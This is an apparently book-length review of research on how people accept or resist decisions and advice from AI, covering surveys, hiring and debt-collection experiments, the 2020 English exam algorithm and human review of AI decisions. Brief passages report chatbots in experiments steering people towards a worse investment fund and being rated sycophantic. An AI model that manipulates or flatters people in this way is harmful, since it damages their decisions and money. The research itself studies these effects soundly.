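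Reactions to AI differ between individuals as well as between countries. PsyPost's *Your psychological needs predict whether you will accept an AI companion* describes an analysis of 35,018 internet users in 35 countries that links people's willingness to hand tasks to AI with their needs for autonomy, competence and connection with others.

A country's average may also hide groups who distrust the people in charge locally. If a town's only loan officer favours relatives, a resident would compare the program with that officer. Little research tests this with real officials. In *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025) asked 55 Colombian students whether they would consult an AI chatbot, a voice assistant, a peer, an adult or a priest in 30 factual, emotional and moral situations. Students chose adults most often (35 percent of choices), followed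 by chatbots (28 percent). Those who trusted priests, peers and adults less chose the chatbot more often.

The researchers call this "deferred trust", because people who distrust humans transfer their reliance to a machine. The sample is tiny for the machine-learning models they used, and choosing whom to ask for advice is very different from having an official decide. This study and the British street search make the idea plausible, but they don't show how common such people are.

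### Falling aversion in experiments

In the experiments that Zehnle and colleagues collected, aversion has shrunk over the years. The table groups the results by year of publication.

| Period | Feelings | Judgements such as competence | Behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before 2010 | −0.09 | −0.51 | −0.71 |
| 2010 to 2014 | −0.72 | −0.40 | no estimate |
| 2015 to 2019 | −0.60 | −0.31 | −0.32 |
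| 2020 onwards | −0.17 | 0.02 | −0.19 |

Since 2020, people in experiments have judged AI to be about as competent as humans. Their feelings about AI have also become much less negative, but still favour humans. The early estimates are unreliable because only 43 of 440 effect sizes date from before 2015. Li and colleagues also found that *d* rose by about 0.02 a year.

The newest studies in Zehnle's collection date from 2023, so few of them can have been designed after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

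### Rising opposition in Switzerland

Surveys from before and after that date show the opposite change. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,514 people in Switzerland in early 2022 and 1,488 in the summer of 2023, weighting both samples to represent the population. Participants rated how acceptable it would be for an AI system to make each of seven decisions, from detecting fake news to releasing a prisoner. They also chose who should decide, with four options ranging from AI alone to a human without AI.

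| Answer, averaged over the seven decisions | Early 2022 | Summer 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI is "not acceptable at all" | 23.9% | 30.1% |
| AI is "definitely acceptable" | 13.1% | 10.5% |
| Only a human should decide | 18.0% | 25.5% |
| An AI can decide alone | 7.9% | 6.7% |

Most people still wanted humans and AI to share the work, though the proportion fell from 72 to 67 percent. In both years, people found it least acceptable for AI to decide whether to release prisoners, whether to end a patient's therapy and whom to interview for a job. People with university degrees hardly changed their views, while those with less education became more critical. Women became significantly less accepting of AI in five of the seven decisions, while men did so only in the loan decision.

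Different people took part in the two waves, so the surveys show how views changed across the population but not which individuals changed their minds. They also cannot prove that ChatGPT caused the change, because press coverage and political debate about AI grew at the same time. By the second wave, 45 percent of respondents had tried ChatGPT. Both questionnaires defined AI the same way, with examples such as voice assistants and self-driving cars, but respondents in 2023 may well have pictured a chatbot.

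The experiments and the surveys conflict less than they seem to, because they ask different questions of different people. The experiments measure the difference between reactions to a human and to an AI, usually among fairly young volunteers (the average age in Zehnle's collection is 34). The Swiss respondents were about 50 on average, and they judged whether an AI should have the power to decide at all. Someone could think an AI would assess a prisoner as competently as a parole officer and still oppose letting it decide. As AI improves, more people may come to think it is competent, while also worrying more about giving it the decision because that prospect is more realistic.

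### Unease about AI and reactions to a decision

Opinion polls often ask even broader questions. The Pew Research Center regularly asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned or more excited. The share who were more concerned rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 52 percent in 2023, and was 50 percent in 2025. This rise happened over roughly the same period as the Swiss one, but the question doesn't mention decisions by AI, so people who are concerned may be thinking of lost jobs, fake videos or their children's homework.

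Such unease is a poor predictor of how people react to a particular decision. In the second Swiss survey, about 40 percent of respondents found it entirely acceptable for AI to detect fake news, but only about 3 percent would accept AI ending a patient's therapy without human oversight. The same people answered both questions, so their general attitude to AI can't explain the gap. Baumann and colleagues contrast their results with a British survey from before ChatGPT, in which people saw more benefits than concerns. The British survey covered many everyday uses, such as virtual assistants, while theirs covered only consequential decisions.

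The distinction also affects what emotions are evidence of. When Lee's participants said that Jayln would feel bad about an algorithm's evaluation, they were reacting to a decision about one person, whereas people who tell Pew they are worried are reacting to a technology and its place in society. A hospital that drops its diagnostic software because of the polls may be responding to fears about unemployment. A bank that sees calm national polling may be surprised by how angry its customers are when a program refuses them a loan.

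## Whether feelings about AI decisions change what people accept

A customer who is furious that a program refused a loan may still accept the refusal because appealing takes time and no other bank is nearby, while one who is barely annoyed may appeal because the form takes two minutes. To find out whether feelings matter in practice, researchers have to look at what people do. People can accept an AI in four ways. They can choose it when a human is also available, as when a job applicant picks an AI interviewer. They can follow its advice, moving towards a recommendation they could have ignored. They can do what it asks, such as repay a debt. They can also let its decision stand, without appealing, complaining, suing or protesting. The engineer whose application a program rejected never got to choose the program and can only contest its decision.

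### Choosing the algorithm and preferring the human's decisions

In *Ruled by robots*, Chugunova and Luhan (2022) ran an online experiment, mostly with students, about sharing money. Each participant earned tokens, worth real euros, by luck (a coin toss), effort (counting zeros in a grid under a time limit) and talent (a puzzle from an intelligence test). The economists then paired participants, and a third party decided whether to leave each kind of token where it was, split it evenly or give it all to one player. Participants chose whether that third party would be an algorithm or another person, who received a flat fee and was told to "make a fair decision".

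The algorithm based its decisions on an earlier survey of 506 people. For instance, when one player had earned 100 tokens by effort and the other none, 76 percent of those people had left the tokens alone and 22 percent had split them, so the algorithm chose each option with the same probability. It made a separate random draw for each kind of token.

Participants chose an algorithm over a human to divide money in about 64 percent of 1,152 choices. Chugunova and Luhan had expected most to choose the human, since sharing money is a moral question and earlier studies had found that people want humans to settle those. They had also expected fear of favouritism to push people towards the algorithm, so they told some participants that the human would know which of two paintings each player preferred, a trivial difference that can still make people favour their own side. This did not change how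 often participants chose the algorithm.

Participants then saw the decisions and rated their satisfaction with them and their fairness on seven-point scales. When Chugunova and Luhan compared each person's ratings of the two kinds of decider, human decisions scored about a quarter of a point higher on both questions. In a broader analysis that included people who had not been able to choose a decider, human decisions scored higher only on satisfaction, by a smaller margin that was barely significant. Participants who got the decider they had asked for were no happier than those who did not.

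Consistency mattered much more than who decided. Participants tolerated an even split or no redistribution at all, even if they would have chosen differently. They objected when a decision followed no single principle, for example by sharing out tokens earned through talent but not those won by a coin toss. Such a decision lowered satisfaction by 0.76 points and perceived fairness by 1.38. In the published version, *Ruled by robots* (2024), 13 percent of the algorithm's decisions were inconsistent in this way, compared with 3 percent of the humans' decisions, because of the separate random draws. So some of the disappointment came from the program's inconsistency, though the humans kept a small lead after the analysis allowed for this.

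People can also prefer a human adviser even when AI advice satisfies them more. In *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (2025), 1,176 people received investment recommendations from either ChatGPT or a financial professional. They followed ChatGPT's recommendations more often and were more satisfied with them. But when participants in one of the experiments could choose their adviser, most chose the professional. In both studies, people chose based on a general idea of humans and machines, then reacted to what they got. An employer who asks staff whether they want an AI to allocate bonuses will therefore learn about that general idea, but not much about how staff will feel a year later.

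### Job interviews with an AI

The largest test of what people choose when the stakes are real comes from hiring, where participants in Lee's 2018 experiment expected an algorithm to make Alex feel bad. In 2025 the economists Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel reported a field experiment in which a recruitment firm randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs in the Philippines to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two.

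Of the applicants who could choose their interviewer, 78 percent chose the AI. Applicants the AI interviewed were 12 percent more likely to receive a job offer (roughly 9.7 in every 100 applicants instead of 8.7), 18 percent more likely to start the job and 17 percent more likely to still be there after a month. They accepted offers at about the same rate as other applicants and rated the interview about as highly. Professional recruiters had predicted that the AI would do worse. About 5 percent of applicants ended the call because they did not want to talk to a machine.

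These results don't refute Lee's, because the AI only asked the questions. A human recruiter evaluated every interview and decided whom to hire, so no applicant faced a decision made without human review. Convenience may also explain part of the 78 percent, since an AI can call at any hour. Applicants with lower test scores were more likely to choose the AI, possibly because they expected a person to judge them more harshly, but Jabarian and Henkel could not observe the reason directly. The experiment does show that the dislike of AI in hiring, which surveys repeatedly find, need not stop people from choosing an AI interviewer when a job is at stake.

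### Following advice that people say they don't want

Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes, psychologists based in Britain, tested whether people who prefer human advisers also listen to them more. *Ненавидите нейросети?* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, describes their three experiments, which the *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin* published in November 2026. More than 1,250 participants first said whether they would rather get financial advice from a human or an AI, and most preferred a human. They then made an investment decision with real money at stake, were randomly assigned a recommendation from a human or an AI, and could change the amount.

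People moved about as far towards the AI's advice as towards the human's. In one experiment, those who trusted AI less were more likely to want a human adviser, but they were no less receptive to the AI's recommendations. Musso and Kappes suggest that people can dislike AI for reasons that have little to do with the quality of a particular piece of advice.

Musso's earlier poster, *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* (2023), reports two experiments. In the first, people on average mildly preferred a human adviser, scoring 56.78 on a scale from 0 (strong preference for an AI) to 100 (strong preference for a human), with 50 meaning indifference. Musso measured the effect of the advice with the same ratio as Logg and colleagues. It averaged 0.43, so someone who had planned to invest 40 dollars and was advised to invest 60 would typically end up investing about 48.60. As an exception,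 people with a strong preference for either kind of adviser did take more advice from that kind. Feelings about AI may therefore affect behaviour only in the minority of people who feel strongly.

This is hard to reconcile with the meta-analysis that the American Marketing Association summarised, in which people who had to act on advice clearly preferred a human's. One difference is that people in the investment experiments could not choose their adviser and only decided how far to follow the advice. Most would have chosen a human if given the option, and the meta-analysis may reflect that preference.

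People can also think highly of an AI adviser without changing what they do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026), participants decided on a donation after discussing it with a chatbot, after discussing it with another person, or without any advice. They rated the chatbot as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human adviser, but also as more sycophantic. The chatbots shared more facts and gave more reasons. Donations were the same in all three groups. Since human advice did not change donations either, the most likely explanation is that people already knew what they wanted to give.

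Neither dislike of AI nor a warning seems to protect people from bad advice. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), participants chose between two index funds, one of which was better in every respect. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people choosing it by more than 20 percentage points, and a chatbot that promoted the worse fund lowered it by almost 30. Human advisers paid to promote a fund had a smaller effect. According to the University of Bayreuth (2026), the chatbot's influence did not measurably fall when it was presented as a "bank AI" and participants were told that the bank could profit from their choice. People are usually suspicious of a human salesperson with a declared interest. Garvey and colleagues found that a chatbot's apparent lack of greed makes bad offers easier to accept, and this impression may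 persist even when people are told that the chatbot's owner stands to gain.

People also follow an AI when investing their own savings. *Generative AI and Retail Investment* (Baldinger, 2026) linked American investors' questions to an AI assistant with their later trades. After they began using the assistant, investors shifted 7.6 percentage points from individual stocks to index funds, which reduced their losses from holding too few different investments. But these investors had chosen to use the assistant, so the result provides little evidence about people who dislike AI.

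Advice can affect people even when they reject it. Salvador (2026), in *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions*, reports an experiment by Leily Soleimanof and Derrick Neufeld of Ivey Business School, published in August 2026. After a short conversation, each of 440 participants decided how much money to give another player, predicted how much the other player had given them, and rated their confidence in the prediction. They then saw an estimate labelled as coming from an AI, which the researchers had set above or below the participant's own. Confidence fell afterwards, most of all among those who rejected the estimate. A manager who overrules an AI's recommendation may likewise feel worse about their own decision.

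Every group in the experiment saw advice, so some of the drop may come from thinking about the same question twice. Among participants whose confidence matched their accuracy, 48 percent of those with low confidence moved towards the AI's estimate, compared with 14 percent of those with high confidence. For these participants, confidence was a sensible guide to when to listen to the AI.

### Doing what an algorithm asks

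Compliance differs from following advice because the person is supposed to do as they are told. Employees often have no strong feelings about following routine instructions. Chugunova and Luhan cite a 2020 field experiment by Bai and colleagues in a warehouse of the Chinese retailer Alibaba, where either a computer terminal or a human manager gave workers lists of items to collect. Workers with the terminal thought their lists were fairer, and they picked items almost 20 percent more efficiently. This fits Lee's factory and coffee shop stories, in which people hardly minded an algorithm's instructions, and it adds that a sense of fairness may affect output.

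Workers can also adjust their effort to the standard they expect a machine to set. In a 2019 study by Strobel that Chugunova and Luhan also discuss, people put in less effort when an automatic system, instead of a person, set the performance they needed for a bonus. They apparently expected the automatic threshold to be lower, and resentment of the machine had little to do with their reduced effort.

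Someone who is behind on a loan often knows that they should pay, and a debt collector's job is to make them feel obliged to. *How Good Is AI at Twisting Arms?* (2025), by the economist James Choi and three colleagues, describes a randomised experiment that compared AI and human callers contacting people who had missed payments on consumer loans. The AI callers collected substantially less than the human callers. When humans took over from the AI on the sixth day, they recovered much of the difference but not all of it. A year later, borrowers who had first heard from an AI had still repaid less, by about one percent of the original late payment, and were also more likely to miss later payments.

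The researchers think part of the reason is that a promise to an AI feels less binding. Breaking a promise to pay on Friday lets a person down, but not a program. The researchers observed repayments and promises, not guilt, so the emotional part of this explanation is an inference. It is plausible because the AI could state the amount, deadline and penalty as accurately as a person could.

People may likewise put up with more from a machine because they expect less of it. The European's *People act more rationally when they think they are dealing with AI* reports 2026 research in which people were more likely to accept an unfair offer from an AI than a similar one from a person. Suhas Vijayakumar, one of the researchers, speculates that people expect reciprocity and "emotional fairness" from other humans. The finding agrees with Sanfey's 2003 experiment but conflicts with other 2026 experiments,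 in which people punished unfair machines as often as unfair humans, so the question is unsettled.

If people owe a machine nothing and expect nothing from it, a company that automates customer contact will find some customers easier to deal with and others harder. Customers may react more calmly to a poor offer or, as in Choi and Chao's stories, a dismissal, but they may also feel freer to break their word.

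### Arguing with a machine

People who contest a decision usually hope to change somebody's mind. In studies described in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to an AI and others believed they were talking to another participant, but a language model wrote all the replies and argued against each participant's initial opinion. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were more persuaded.

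When Tomaino's team asked why, many people said an AI cannot hold a real opinion, or has a fixed one that its makers built in. They saw no point in arguing with it. Someone refused by a program may feel the same and give up, but the stakes in these conversations were so low that extending the finding from exercise to a benefits claim is a guess. If the guess is right, a low number of complaints about an automated system is poor evidence that people are content with it.

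People who do contest such a system tend to take their complaint to the humans responsible for it. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022), in *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, mention the teachers in Houston, Texas, who sued their school district over an algorithm that scored their performance and could lead to their dismissal. The teachers argued in 2017 that the score unfairly deprived them of their constitutional rights. Their complaint was about procedure, and they could have made the same one about a secretive human inspector.

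### The English exam algorithm of 2020

The best-known case of public anger ending an algorithmic system began when the pandemic closed English schools and the government cancelled the summer exams. Teachers submitted the grade they thought each student would have got and ranked their students within each subject. The exam regulator, Ofqual, expected teachers to be generous, so it used a statistical model to calculate how many of each grade a school should receive, based mainly on the school's past results and its current students' earlier exam scores. It then assigned those grades to students in the order of the teachers' ranking.

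A-level results, which decide university places, came out on 13 August. The model had lowered 39.1 percent of teachers' grades, most of them by a single grade, and raised 2.2 percent. Some students lost university places. Students protested outside the education department and swore at "the algorithm" in their chants. On 17 August the government backed down and gave every student the teacher's grade or the model's, whichever was higher. The prime minister, Boris Johnson, later blamed a "mutant algorithm".

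Much of the anger was about the results rather than the use of a model. The protests began after the grades came out, although Ofqual had announced months earlier that it would use a statistical model, and they ended when students got better grades. The model's grades were not harsh overall, with 27.6 percent of A-level entries in England getting one of the two top grades, up from about 25 percent in 2019. But the teachers' grades put the figure at about 38 percent, and students compared their results with what their teachers had expected of them, not with earlier students' results.

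People also had good reason to object to how the model worked. A brilliant student at a school with poor past results could lose a grade because of how earlier students had done. This is literally uniqueness neglect, since the model used almost no information about individual students except their place in a ranking. It also relied more on teachers' grades in very small classes, because past results are a poor guide to how a handful of students will do. Small classes are more common in private schools, where the share of top grades rose by 4.7 percentage points, compared with 2 points in comprehensive schools. An official applying the same rules by hand would have produced the same injustices.

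Ireland also cancelled its exams in 2020 and used a statistical model to adjust teachers' grades, but after watching England it removed schools' past results from the model. The model lowered about 17 percent of the grades. Some students went to court, but the system stayed in place. Ireland had other advantages, including time to prepare the public, so the comparison can't show exactly how much each difference mattered. It suggests that people will put up with an algorithm in an emotional and important matter if it takes less away from them and leaves out the rule they find most insulting. In Hobson's policing experiment, too, the result of a decision affected trust more than who made it.

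The algorithm still mattered in at least two ways. It graded everyone at once, so hundreds of thousands of students had the same grievance on the same morning and could protest together. If thousands of individual examiners had been too strict, each student would have had a separate complaint. The algorithm also gave angry people something to blame, and politicians were happy to blame it too. Officials had decided to hold grades down and had chosen the data, but it was convenient to attribute those decisions to "the algorithm".

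### Putting a human in the courtroom

If people mind a decision less when a person is involved, involving one could make AI decisions more acceptable. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, which looked at judicial decisions, where aversion to AI is among the strongest. The gap is the difference in how fair people find the same kind of judgement when a human makes it and when a machine does. Across two experiments, 7,651 people evaluated decisions about a criminal sentence, about bail and in arbitration, where the parties let a private judge settle their dispute. The decider was a human, an algorithm, or a human who read an algorithm's recommendation and made the final decision.

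The hybrid procedure closed the gap, even when the human barely examined the recommendation. Chen and colleagues call this danger "human-washing", in which a nominal check by a person makes a flawed algorithm look legitimate. The gap closed completely among White participants and among conservatives, but only partly among Black liberals. They may have more reason to doubt that a human in an American court is a safeguard, though the summary figures don't show why their reaction differed.

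Hermstrüwer and Langenbach had found something similar outside the courts. Their participants read about police using predictions to decide where to patrol, about school admissions, or about matching refugees with towns where they are likely to settle well. Each read one of four versions of the procedure.

| Version | Who analyses the case | Who decides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human | A person | A person |
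| High involvement | An algorithm, and always a person too | A person |
| Low involvement | An algorithm, and sometimes a person too | A person, usually on the algorithm's analysis alone |
| Machine | An algorithm | The algorithm, and no one can override it |

People rated the procedure with high human involvement as the fairest and the machine-only procedure as the least fair, partly because they thought the procedures differed in accuracy. They rated the human-only procedure and the one in which a machine did most of the work about equally fair, between those two extremes. The human-only procedure did relatively badly in the policing story, which fits Hobson's explanation that the British public doubts officers' instincts.

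The study's design may partly explain this indifference. Each participant saw only one procedure, so someone who read that an official "sometimes" conducts a separate analysis had nothing to compare it with, and may have pictured a sensible person who checks the difficult cases. Participants who saw the high and low versions side by side would probably tell them apart. But people affected by real decisions also see only one procedure, and they rarely learn how long the reviewer spent on their case.

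European data protection law gives people a general right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a fully automated decision, and the EU's AI Act requires that humans can effectively oversee high-risk systems. In the 2023 Swiss survey, two-thirds of answers favoured some division of work between humans and AI. An agency could satisfy the public by having an official approve the AI's decisions without properly reviewing them. Preventing this would require a rule about what the reviewer must do and a check that they do it.

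### Explanations and the wish to appeal

Explaining the decision is the other common remedy. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a November 2026 press release, describes a study by researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin. They asked 859 British adults to imagine losing a court case that a judge had decided with AI assistance. One group learned how the AI worked, another learned how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation. Participants answered on seven-point scales.

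| | No explanation | With an explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence that the process is reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional trust in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI works), 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

An explanation made people 0.8 to 0.9 points less inclined to appeal, but on average they still leaned towards appealing. It raised their confidence in the process more than their emotional trust. Feeling respected accounted for 61 to 72 percent of the link between explanations and trust, which is consistent with older research on procedural fairness. This suggests that part of the insult of an algorithmic decision comes from the institution's failure to give reasons, which it can correct without making its software warmer.

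Fewer appeals are an improvement only if the decisions are right. The study did not vary whether the ruling was correct, so an explanation could discourage people with a strong case as much as people with a weak one. An explanation can also leave out what decided the case, as the judges' written reasons apparently did in the war crimes experiment. Participants in the 2026 study lost only an imaginary case, and a real litigant facing prison or a large debt may appeal even if the court explains its decision politely.

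### What a human reviewer adds

A human reviewer could add emotional judgement in the full sense by reading the file, feeling pity, unease or suspicion, and letting that feeling influence the decision. This requires time, information about the person and the power to overrule the algorithm. An official who approves the recommendation in a few seconds has none of these and no occasion to feel anything. Participants in the experiments by Chen and colleagues were reassured even by minimal scrutiny, so reviewers seem to increase acceptance mostly through the appearance of human judgement.

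*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025) supports this reading. A European savings bank gave customers investment advice either from an AI alone or from an AI and a human banker who had the final say. Customers followed the advice more closely when the banker was involved. The study concludes that this was mainly because her involvement acted as a cue that gave the advice more emotional appeal, not because they thought she had improved it. Customers ended up better off because the advice was sound, but the same cue would have cost them money if the advice had been unsound.

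Reviewers who take the job seriously do contribute to decisions, but their contribution is not always emotional and does not always improve the result. Most American judges who overrode a bail algorithm did worse than the algorithm, and the few who did better seem to have relied on extra information. People who ask for human review may be hoping the reviewer will show them mercy, but they rarely consider that the reviewer might dislike them instead.

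The appearance of human review has some value if there is substance behind it. People can write to a named reviewer, and a bad decision can embarrass that reviewer, which matters if people see no point in arguing with a machine. That benefit may shrink as automated decisions become familiar. According to the University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers*, people judged human decision-makers more harshly after researchers prompted them to think about AI decision-making. An official's signature may reassure people less once they routinely ask whether a machine would have been fairer.
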